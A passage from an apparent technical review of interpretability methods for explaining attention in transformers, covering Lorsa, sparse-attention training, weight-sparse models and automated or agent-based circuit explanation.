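This gives the layer many simple outputs but doesn't simplify how attention forms. Each layer of Pythia-160M now has 96 QK circuits to explain instead of 12, and each circuit is as large as before. He et al. list the shared circuits as a significant limitation. They suggest that some units may need several dimensions, since induction has to match many different previous tokens.

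Training compares only the outputs, so the learned circuits also may not attend for the same reasons as the model. One experiment gives indirect evidence about this. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when its QK circuits started from random values, 11.2% when they started from the model's own, and 12.4% when the model's circuits were held fixed. He and colleagues conclude that Lorsa learns something the original circuits lack. But the original circuits work almost as well, so the output is only weak evidence for one account of the attention over the other.

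Most Lorsa units never became active, even after a search for better training settings. Lorsa also tended to make large errors on the same tokens as SAEs trained on the same layer, which suggests that both methods miss some of the same structure. Early attempts to find units that act through another unit's queries or keys, as in an induction circuit, failed. When He and colleagues did trace induction in a two-layer model built from Lorsa units and transcoders, they went back to multiplying pairs of features.

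### Attribution graphs with attention nodes

OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, has since combined the two kinds of replacement. In February 2026, the team announced "complete replacement models" in its software library, *Llamascopium*. These models use transcoders for the MLPs and Lorsa for the attention layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, made the method available on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, where anyone can generate such graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B.

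The new graphs show attention steps as separate nodes instead of including them in longer edges. A reader can open one of these nodes, see the texts on which the unit is most active, and see which earlier tokens supplied the information.

An earlier, similar experiment gives reason for moderate expectations. Jermyn and colleagues added SAE features for the outputs of attention layers to their attribution graphs. This helped less than they hoped, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. Lorsa nodes have an advantage over those features. Different heads can contribute to the same SAE feature on different prompts, but a Lorsa unit always has the same QK circuit, so a researcher can ask why it attended where it did.

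To answer that question, the graphs provide the same kinds of lists, which a person still has to interpret. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how selecting a Lorsa node shows the features with the largest marginal contributions to its attention, and the pairs of query-side and key-side features that contribute most.

The replacement could make the full list longer. In a model built from such parts, the residual stream is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs, plus errors. If 64 Lorsa units and 64 transcoder features were active at each token in each of ten layers, every token would have 1,280 active features, and each attention score would contain about 1.6 million pairs. One SAE on the residual stream could describe the same state with perhaps a hundred features.

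A graph's reliability also depends on the accuracy of the whole replacement. The earlier Lorsa experiments measured the 11% to 12% of unexplained variance one layer at a time. That figure is a poor guide to the total error in Qwen3-1.7B, where errors from both kinds of replacement can build up from layer to layer.

### The objection about rank

Luger and colleagues question Lorsa's one-dimensional outputs. A head that copies whatever token it attends to has to write in many directions, one for each kind of content. Lorsa has to divide that behaviour among many units, though it might be easier to understand as one rule. The same problem arises with heads that continue a sequence, from Monday to Tuesday or from 1 to 2, and with two other methods that have one-dimensional outputs, multi-token transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs. These methods split up the output side, which was already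 simple to describe, while the more difficult QK side keeps its high rank.

The catalogue of units that He and colleagues published for Pythia-160M supports the first half of this objection. It lists separate induction units for "ve", for last names, for abbreviations, for words after "and" or "with", and for Italian. Three units in one layer have the same description, "Abbreviations in parentheses".

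The 2025 paper came out before the objection, but its design partly answers it. Units that share a QK circuit attend to the same tokens, so a reader could treat the group as one head with many outputs and recover the copying rule. He and colleagues report that the units in a group often have related functions, but they found no clear connection in meaning in some groups, so grouping by shared circuits would not always restore a single behaviour.

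A larger fixed size for the outputs would not solve the problem either. Jermyn and colleagues grouped the features of their multi-token transcoders by how they used the heads, assuming that features with the same attention pattern might be parts of one behaviour. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no natural boundary between narrow and broad behaviours, although the researchers had expected many small groups for simple word rules and a few large ones for copying.

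Luger and colleagues consider two possibilities for the QK side. Most attentional behaviours may need only two to six dimensions, which researchers have some experience interpreting, or some may need nearly all of a head's dimensions. Lee and colleagues measured one dimension for a category, two or three for order and nine or ten for the identity of an object, all far below the 128 dimensions of a head in Llama-3.1-8B. But the researchers chose which properties to measure, and the swaps left some attention unexplained, so a head's whole behaviour could need many more dimensions.

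The head that selects answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be one of the difficult cases. Luger and colleagues looked for features that the head's key weights map to nearly the same place as the "correct answer" feature. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, which are almost perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. This suggests that many feature pairs follow one general rule, and sorting features by their key vectors could shorten the list. But the researchers have checked only a handful of examples and haven't yet described the rule precisely enough to test it.

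They propose starting with an easier head from an early layer of the same model. It attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, between the pieces of a long word, and from one line break to the previous one. Its queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each of the three behaviours. A successful method should be able to replace this head with three simpler ones, one for each behaviour, that together reproduce its output.

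## Does training a model to attend sparsely reduce the work?

Lorsa and the other learned substitutes are meant to describe a model more simply without changing it. Another option is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye and colleagues do this by further training a pretrained model to attend to as few tokens as possible without getting worse at prediction.

Two small models trained from scratch to add two-digit numbers illustrate the effect of training for sparse attention. Both give correct sums, but the standard model spreads its attention over all the tokens, which makes its method very hard to follow. The other model was trained with a penalty on attention. Its first layer attends to the digits to be added, and its second layer attends to the carry only when there is one.

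### How the training closes an edge

An attention edge connects one query position to one key position in one head. The softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so penalising the weights would leave many small ones through which information could still flow. Draye and colleagues instead give every edge a gate $g_{ij}$ that is either 0 (closed) or 1 (open). Training draws each gate at random, and the probability that it is open is

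$$P(g_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)=\sigma\big(\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\;s_{ij}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The head's output becomes

$$o_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}g_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,v_j.$$

The gates use the head's existing queries and keys, so they add no parameters. In GPT-2, where the head dimension is 64, a gate opens with a probability of 98% at a score of 0.5 and 2% at a score of −0.5.

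The penalty is the expected number of open edges, which is the sum of all these probabilities. Training minimises it subject to a limit on the loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{\text{edges}}\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CE}\le\tau.$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, CE is the average error in predicting the next token, and $\tau$ is the limit on CE, which is meant to be the original model's value. To enforce this limit, training adds $\lambda(\mathrm{CE}-\tau)$ to the penalty and keeps adjusting $\lambda$. If CE is above $\tau$, $\lambda$ rises and prediction counts for more, while if CE is below $\tau$, $\lambda$ falls and training removes more edges.

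The limit on loss is less strict than it may seem. Two versions of the paper give different target losses for GPT-2 (3.2 and 3.5), so it is unclear how closely the model was held to its original loss. The loss is also an average over ordinary text, so rare behaviours add little to it and the limit does little to preserve them.

### What the sparse models achieved

The main experiments used GPT-2 on texts of 64 tokens and the open model OLMo-7B on texts of 512 tokens. About 0.2% of attention edges stayed open in GPT-2 and about 0.4% in OLMo-7B. GPT-2 has 299,520 possible edges across its 144 heads on a 64-token text, so roughly 600 remain, or about four per head. Most tokens therefore attend to nothing in most heads. The sparse OLMo-7B still performed close to the original on several benchmarks.

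Before the extra training, the models relied on more than their strongest attention weights. When Draye and colleagues kept only those weights in earlier experiments with the original GPT-2 and a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, performance fell sharply. The extra training therefore had to rearrange how information moves through the models.

To measure circuits, the researchers ranked heads or attention edges by importance on a task, removed the rest, and counted how many were needed to keep 90% of the correct answer's lead. They tested GPT-2 on indirect object identification (IOI) and completing a span of years, and OLMo-7B on a longer version of IOI and filling in an argument name in a program's documentation. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges. The often-quoted factor of 100 is therefore the top of the range for edges. On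 a separate copying task, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads, while the original needed 61.

Draye and colleagues tested cross-layer transcoders only on GPT-2, because training them for OLMo-7B would have taken too much compute. They trained one set for the original GPT-2 and another for the sparse version, then compared ten attribution graphs. On average, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the connection between two features. A key-query pair here is a pair of tokens in one head, not a pair of features. Software can skip closed edges because they contribute exactly zero, which cut the time per graph from several hours to several minutes.

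For the prompt about the opposite of "large", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the connection to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. All five attend from the last token to "large". Their keys depend mainly on features for "large" and for opposition. Their queries depend mainly on features for text inside quotation marks, because the prompt ends with an opening quotation mark.

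The five heads appear to work side by side, but this may be an artifact of the transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, such transcoders could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps that matched the behaviour. The comparison between the two versions of GPT-2 is less exposed to this problem because both used the same kind of transcoder.

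### Rivals that are closed but still count

Sparse training changes the problem of competition because its gates depend on the absolute scores. In the "Sally" example, suppose all three scores are 3.5 lower, at 0.5 for "Sally", −0.5 for "Tom" and −2.5 for "visiting". The attention weights are still 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But the gate for "Sally" is now almost certainly open, and the other two are almost certainly closed.

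A gate depends only on one token's score, so QK attribution can explain why the gate is open without reference to the other tokens' scores, which it can't do for an attention weight. For example, the "story" pair adds 3 to every score. This doesn't change the softmax weights, but without the pair, "Sally" would score −2.5 and its gate would close.

Tokens still compete for attention because the gate acts after the softmax, and this competition determines how much the head copies through the open gate. "Tom" takes 26% of the attention even though its gate is closed and the head discards it, so lowering the score of "Tom" raises the weight of "Sally". Many tokens with closed gates can also take attention from one with an open gate, as low-scoring tokens do in an ordinary head. Someone who examined only the open edges would miss both effects.

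Training a model to attend sparsely mostly removes one kind of rival for attention, the default token that a head attends to when it finds no match. A head that can close all its gates doesn't need one. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token is largely confined to the first three layers and is about zero from layer 5 onwards (counting from 0), whereas it remains high in the original.

Many of the closed edges have low scores for uninteresting reasons, but others may be closed only because an inhibitory feature pulled the score below zero. This is easier to check than inhibition in an ordinary head, because software can remove each negative contribution in turn and see whether the score becomes positive. But it would have to do this for nearly 299,000 closed edges on a 64-token text, and someone would then have to decide which of the resulting cases matter.

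### The list for each edge stays as long

The gates do not reduce the number of feature pairs behind each score. With 100 active features at each token, an open edge still has 10,000 feature-feature terms. On a 64-token text, GPT-2's total falls from about 3 billion terms to 6 million because fewer edges remain. Reading them at one term per second would take 70 days instead of 95 years. Describing a head's general behavior takes as much work as before, since any pair in the dictionary can still open a gate on some text.

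Draye and colleagues avoided examining feature pairs in their case study by ranking the features that affect the queries and those that affect the keys separately. This gives two short lists, but like the marginal contributions in QK attribution, the lists don't show which query features interact with which key features.

Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity*, made attention sparse in features instead of positions to reduce the computation it needs. Their models, which used GPT-2 and Qwen3 designs, matched ordinary ones. Feature sparsity is more directly relevant to the number of terms per edge, but the features would help explain attention only if people could understand what they meant.

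### Making the weights sparse

A more radical approach simplifies the attention score itself. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which most weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

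The heads in most of these experiments have only 16 dimensions, called channels, and each reads from only a few channels of the residual stream. If a query channel and a key channel each read four residual channels, their contribution to the attention score involves 16 pairs of residual channels. The residual channels also often have readable meanings, so a separate dictionary may be unnecessary.

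One circuit decides whether to close a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP produces one signal that marks an opening quotation mark and another that gives its type. A later head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query is nearly constant, so a single channel explains where the head attends. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

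Tokens still compete for attention in these circuits, but a person can follow the competition. To count how deeply lists are nested, one head attends almost equally to all earlier tokens and so averages a signal for opening brackets. A second head compares this average with a fixed sink in the softmax and responds only if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues correctly inferred that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets.

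The two approaches differ most in cost and scale:

| | Sparse attention | Sparse weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A pretrained model | A new model |
| Largest scale | 7 billion parameters | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters |
| Cost | 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo-7B on one GPU | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an equally capable ordinary model |
| Reduction in circuit size | 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges | About 16 times fewer nonzero weights |
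| Feature pairs per score | Unchanged | Far fewer |

The circuit sizes aren't directly comparable because one column counts token pairs and the other counts weights. The 16-fold reduction is an average over 20 simple tasks in Python code, compared with an ordinary model with a similar loss.

Better software can't remove all the inefficiency of sparse weights. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights leave those units idle. Gao and colleagues consider training a frontier model this way infeasible. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this inefficiency "a terrible cost" to accept for interactions that are certain to be sparse.

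Sparse models still take manual work to explain. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day explaining each of three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple. They also doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without examples of the task. Single weights may be easier to explain than whole circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

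### Does the explanation hold for the original model?

The two addition models already show the difficulty, since they reach the same answers in different ways. Draye and colleagues expect training to reorganise the original circuit rather than preserve it, and their measurements on GPT-2 are consistent with this. The most important heads on IOI and the year task overlapped by about 40% to 50% between the original and sparse versions. Individual attention edges in the sparse version overlapped by only 5% to 10% with the strongest edges of the same head in the original, compared with 2% to 5% when heads were matched at random.

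An explanation of why a sparse head attends to a token will therefore often concern an edge that was not among the original head's strongest. The prompt about opposites is an example. Draye and colleagues describe their result as consistent with Kamath and colleagues' analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the "opposite" features acted on the query side in Claude and act on the key side in the sparse GPT-2. The results don't contradict each other, since the models and prompts differ, but similar overall explanations can involve different reasons for attending.

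Even in a sparse model, an extracted circuit may not work the way the full model does. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the weight-sparse experiments on small models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits. But in one of them, a head that attends strongly to a name in the full model attended equally to every token after pruning, so the circuit didn't show the attention pattern that needed explaining. The circuit still chose the right pronoun because the remaining value channels responded almost only to names.

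Pruning also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, in which the model had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Drori attributes this to the pruning method, not to sparse training, and expects attribution graphs to be more faithful because their pruning doesn't directly optimise performance on the task.

Gao and colleagues tried to link a sparse model to an ordinary one from the start by training them with "bridges", which translate one model's residual stream into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewards accurate translation, as well as good predictions when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other. They then changed one channel in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to close the quotation with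 the other type. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

This is direct evidence of transfer, but it covers only two channels in four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call it preliminary. Both models use corresponding information at the same depth, but their heads may find it through different feature pairs, since different attention scores can produce the same layer output.

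Predictions about new inputs can also help test whether ordinary models share the weight-sparse model's mechanism. The long lists that confused the weight-sparse model also confused ordinary models of similar ability, although nobody had used those models to make the prediction. This makes it more plausible that the models share an averaging mechanism, but other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

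Sparse attention post-training would allow a more specific test, because every head in the new model began as a head in the original. A researcher could take the feature pair that opens a gate in the sparse model, suppress the same features in the original head, and measure whether its attention changes as predicted. To count as evidence, the change would have to be larger than when other features of similar strength are suppressed, and recur on prompts that weren't used to find the explanation. Because the edges overlap so little, each head would need its own test.

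## What do researchers still do by hand, and can language models do it?

Some attention heads take far more work to explain than others. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and each explanation depended on someone noticing something odd, guessing a rule or thinking of a test. Language models can now attempt several of these steps, with mixed results.

### Noticing a rhyme

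The induction head that matches rhymes was the easiest of the four. HeadVis shows all of a model's heads on a scatter plot, and the user chooses a metric for each axis. To find induction heads, Luger and colleagues used a score that measures how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token in ordinary text.

The score compares tokens, so it misses looser matching. Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. The researchers found heads that match words across languages, words with their antonyms, the first items of two lists, and "aunt" with "uncle".

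For the rhyme-matching head, a person had to notice the odd link between "gleam" and "dream" before software could list the feature pairs behind it. Only the head's QK circuit was unusual. Its OV circuit was the same as in literal induction, where the head reads a line break and promotes a line break as the next token.

Software could flag every case in which a supposed induction head attends strongly without a repeated token, but someone first has to specify the rule the head should follow.

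### One head with three behaviours

Another of the four is the early-layer head that handles line breaks, long words and years. Earlier research had studied it because it helps the model work out how long the current line is, and Luger and colleagues noticed the other two behaviours while browsing ordinary text. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, produced separate clusters that supported this impression. The researchers treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation may not affect the attention score.

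A head can have several behaviours without superposition because it can write in several directions. Suppose a simplified head has these matrices:

$$W_{QK}=u_1v_1^\top+u_2v_2^\top,\qquad W_{OV}=o_1r_1^\top+o_2r_2^\top.$$

The terms numbered 1 handle years, and the terms numbered 2 handle long words. When the head attends from "776" to "1", it reads along $r_1$ and writes along $o_1$. When it attends from "ability" to "interpret", it reads along $r_2$ and writes along $o_2$. If $o_1$ and $o_2$ are perpendicular, a later layer can read this head's information about years without interference from its information about long words.

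An MLP neuron has only one output direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. This is called superposition. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the attention head they studied also shares its behaviours with other heads.

Finding the three behaviours did not fully explain any of them. For individual years, QK attribution paired a query-side feature for the last three digits with a key-side feature for "1". This suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999, since the tokenizer splits them all the same way. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

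Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed this limit. An attribution explains a score that someone has chosen to look at, and people usually choose examples where the head attends strongly. The exception covers only 13 of the 1,000 years, so a test on 50 years chosen at random would miss all of them about half the time. Software can easily test all 1,000, but a person had to think of doing it.

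### A rule too vague to test

The answer-selecting head was harder because the researchers couldn't state its rule precisely. Principal component analysis showed one continuous cloud with no clusters. The OV circuit always copied content from the token the head attended to. The QK circuit was the difficult part because it used different features for each kind of text. For example, the query-side feature for multiple choice was never active together with the key-side feature for sentiment.

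The head could therefore have one general behaviour or many that follow the same template. Luger and colleagues think one behaviour is more likely, but say they don't have a "crisp enough hypothesis" to validate. The rule "attend to the content that is relevant to what comes next" is hard to refute, because after seeing which token the head attended to, someone can usually find a reason it was relevant. A testable rule must identify the relevant token in advance.

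The researchers could use such a rule to check every example in their dataset, or have a language model do it. Like a person, a language model without a rule could accept almost anything as a match.

### The odd one out

The remaining head, which favours foreign cities over a country's own, responds mostly to places, people and teams, but its examples were confusing. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but not from "Nets" to Kidd, although he is best known as a Net. This suggested that the head might attend to things that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues tested this with sentences they wrote themselves, and the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid.

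The researchers then generated 185 sentences, each of which listed five cities and wrongly placed one of them in the same country as the other four. In 98% of the sentences, attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention did not depend on which city was foreign, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The head's weights produce this effect by reversing the sign of a similarity. In the residual stream, after averages are subtracted, the vectors for a country and its own cities have a mean cosine similarity of +0.17. The head's query and key matrices turn this into −0.47. Luger and colleagues call the mechanism same-set suppression.

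The 98% measures how reliably the rule works on sentences designed to test it, not how much of the head's behaviour the rule covers. When the researchers returned to ordinary text, some of the strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others had no odd one out. They think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

In one example that seemed to make no sense, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". QK attribution showed that the largest contribution came from an "Ivory Coast" feature on the query side and a "Zambia" feature on the key side. The text was about a trip to Zambia, so Ivory Coast was the country that didn't fit.

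To test this explanation, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the Zambian capital, Lusaka, it was 0.10. Across the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. These results support suppression, since attention was much lower with Zambia than with a typical replacement. But 0.27 is still far below 0.87, so naming a different country is not enough to explain why attention was so high with Ivory Coast.

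The researchers still had to explain why a feature for Zambia was active on the word "a". The only related word earlier in the text was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. No one could have found the reason from the tokens alone, so the researchers ranked all heads by how much they attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", and found one whose OV circuit writes the Zambia features. Software did the ranking, but a person first had to guess which two tokens to compare.

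### Grouping features automatically

Much of the work on automation concerns attribution graphs rather than individual heads. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) calculates a graph and provides tools for labelling features, grouping similar ones into "supernodes" and testing the result by intervention. The user still has to do the labelling and grouping, which can take one or two hours for a full graph. The library builds its graphs with frozen attention, so automating their interpretation can't explain why heads attended where they did.

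Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a set of short prompts. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model proposes concepts such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and a person checks them. The model also writes a short prompt for each concept, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas". Software then records the token on which each feature is most active. A feature that peaks on "Texas" is labelled "Texas", and one that peaks on "is" before "Austin" is labelled "Say (Austin)".

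Two scores measure how much of a graph the selected features cover. Replacement is the share of the influence from input to output that passes through features rather than errors. Completeness is the share of incoming connections, weighted by influence, that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. Features outside the selection count as errors. Birardi and Paulo report 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness in their summary of two prompts about capitals. Their detailed figures give about 0.57 and 0.83 for these prompts, and 0.54 and 0.83 for all five they tested.

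These scores depend on which features are selected and hardly on how the software groups or names them, so a selection with every label wrong could score just as well. The method also depends on suitable test prompts. For a French prompt about opposites, English test prompts produced no valid groups, and the results improved only after someone added French ones and adjusted the settings.

Network-motif analysis, a technique from biology, counts small patterns of connections in a graph and ignores what the features mean. In one such pattern, a feature influences another both directly and through an intermediate feature. An informal analysis of 99 attribution graphs found that this pattern was more common in every one than in randomly rewired graphs. The overall motif profiles were very similar for arithmetic, code and safety prompts. Such counts could help a researcher find unusual graphs,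 but they don't explain what a graph computes. Neither this analysis nor probe prompting explains why a head attends where it does, because both start from graphs with fixed attention.

### Language models as annotators

A language model can also group features by reading their descriptions. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five example texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest in batches, and revised the groups. Each graph cost about 5 to 60 cents.

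Researchers compared automatic groups of features with the groups in 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which of ten candidate features belonged to the group. It was right 81% of the time for automatic groups made from the 50 most influential features, and 67% of the time for human groups. In another test, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated features in the group, and it scored about 82% for both kinds of group.

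The picking test favours the automatic method because that method forms its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the judge reads. People also consider where features occur in a graph and how they connect, and may group features with different descriptions because they play the same role. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores this information. On arithmetic prompts, the method's labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

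The method did better on 100 questions about capitals that required the model to identify a state or country before naming its capital. It found a group for this intermediate step in 97 cases. A manual check of the other three graphs found relevant features that the method had missed in two and none in the third. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. These interventions test whether the groups affect the answer, but the researchers already knew which intermediate step to look for.

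Researchers also tried an open-ended search. The method annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, and another language model selected ten for people to review. The reviewers found two interesting. In one, river features were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". People didn't have to read the other 990 graphs, but they still had to judge the final ten, and no one knows how many interesting graphs the search missed.

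Using the same instructions for attention could exclude the features that explain it. The instructions tell GPT-5 mini to leave out most features for punctuation, grammar and text structure, because these seldom help explain a factual answer. But the rhyme-matching head relied on a feature for line breaks, and the sparse GPT-2 that Draye and colleagues studied relied on features for text inside quotation marks.

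*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups MLP neurons by what they do instead of how a language model describes them. It calculates which input tokens contributed to each neuron's activation and which output tokens the neuron promoted, then groups neurons with similar profiles. The researchers choose the number of groups by hand. One language model then describes each group, and another tries to predict the profile from the description.

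On eight groups that people had selected, the predictions from human and automatic descriptions of the inputs correlated about equally well with the real profiles (0.78 and 0.77). For the outputs, automatic descriptions did better (0.81, against 0.65 for human ones). But the software chose the best of 20 automatic descriptions using the same score, on the same prompts that the language model had used to write them. It would be fairer to choose the description using one set of prompts and score it on another.

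The groups were useful in a study of a prompt that sometimes made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful medical advice. Switching off one group raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%. However, the labels did not always describe what the groups did. Switching off a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" prevented harmful answers entirely, and Arora and colleagues suspect this group handles following instructions in general.

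*ADAG* doesn't explain attention either, because it holds the softmax fixed and keeps its calculations from passing through queries and keys. Arora and colleagues suggest adding QK attributions as another kind of profile, but leave this to future work.

### Agents that run experiments

Besides labelling a list of features, Luger and colleagues wrote new prompts and chose interventions. Researchers have begun to give these tasks to agents, which are language models that can use software tools, look at the results and decide what to do next.

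*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, describes a 2024 pipeline that automated descriptions of attention heads in a fixed sequence of steps. It starts with a neuron that predicts a particular token, finds prompts that activate the neuron strongly, identifies the heads responsible, and generates explanations for them.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 choose its own experiments. They gave it the components of six circuits that people had already explained in models from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B. The agent could view attention patterns, see which tokens an intermediate state promoted, and replace a component's output with that component's output on another prompt. For each component, it proposed, tested and revised several hypotheses, using about 14 tool calls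 on average.

The agent wrote contrast prompts much as a person would. For heads involved in indirect object identification, it replaced giving with talking, or had both people in the sentence do something. But writing its own prompts did not consistently improve its descriptions. The same language model matched the published descriptions about as well when given a fixed set of experimental results in a single request.

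The comparison with published explanations is less informative than it seems. A judge model had to match each description to one of only two to seven published ones for that circuit, so even a vague description could be matched. Claude Opus 4.1 also showed signs of memorising at least one of the circuits, and it could guess other answers from superficial clues. Haklay and colleagues therefore propose testing whether components with the same description can replace each other in the model, which requires no published answer.

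To reduce the effect of attention sinks, the tool that showed the agent attention weights left out the first token and rescaled the other weights. If a head gave 90% of its attention to the first token and 6% to "Sally", the tool would show 60% on "Sally". This helps the agent find meaningful matches but hides that the head usually attends mostly to the first token.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of memorised answers by using models with a known design. A compiler turns small programs for tasks such as counting and sorting into transformers, and further training makes their weights more like those of ordinary models. The benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 components, and the original programs show what each component does.

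The agent HyVE examines each component, proposes a role for it, and tests that role by writing and running code for an intervention. If the test refutes the role, HyVE proposes another. It then assigns the component to one of five categories, describes its role, and describes the task of the whole circuit. The table shows the results with four language models.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
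|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task description | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The agents chose the right category more often than the 44% they would have got by always choosing the most common one, so they learned something from their experiments. They were much better at choosing a category than at describing a role accurately. Two language models scored the descriptions, and the lower score counted. People checked the scoring on 17 components and mostly agreed with it (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76 for roles and 0.80 for tasks).

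The stronger language models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Most failures came later, when an agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that failed or never settled on a hypothesis. Luger and colleagues, by contrast, struggled to state any hypothesis for the answer-selecting head. Guessing a component's role is probably easier in the benchmark, because its circuits perform small, well-defined tasks and have about two components on average. The averages also mostly describe MLPs, since only 43 of the 163 components are attention components.

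HyVE was also fairly successful on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the ordinary way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained 6 correctly and 3 partially. However, researchers had already published this circuit, so memorisation could have helped. In both agent studies, people chose the circuit in advance, so the agents did not have to find an interesting head among thousands.

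### Does an explanation predict anything new?

An agent that writes a description of an attention head and then finds supporting examples hasn't verified the description. To verify it, someone has to settle the wording, use it to predict where the head will attend on new prompts, and compare the predictions with the real attention weights. The new prompts should include cases where, according to the description, the head won't attend.

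Human explanations can fail this test too. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that repeated the published label would have scored well against the human explanation, even though the label is wrong for most of these examples.

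Testing an explanation on new prompts from the same narrow template is also not enough. Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. They suggest automatically merging graphs from many prompts. For an attention head, the equivalent would be testing a proposed rule on both ordinary text and prompts designed to isolate the rule. Same-set suppression did very well on designed sentences, but it was much less clear how well it fit ordinary text.

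Rules that software can run, like the skip-gram rules of Friedman and colleagues, make these tests easier. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) goes further by replacing attention heads with programs and measuring how well the model still performs. A program has to produce attention on every input, so difficult cases aren't left to a reader's judgement.

Good performance after replacing a head with a program can be misleading if the model didn't need the head. In GPT-2 and TinyLlama-1.1B, replacing the most dispensable heads with programs had nearly the same effect on benchmark scores as deleting them, up to about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. The programs did better than deletion only once the replacements included heads that affected benchmark scores.
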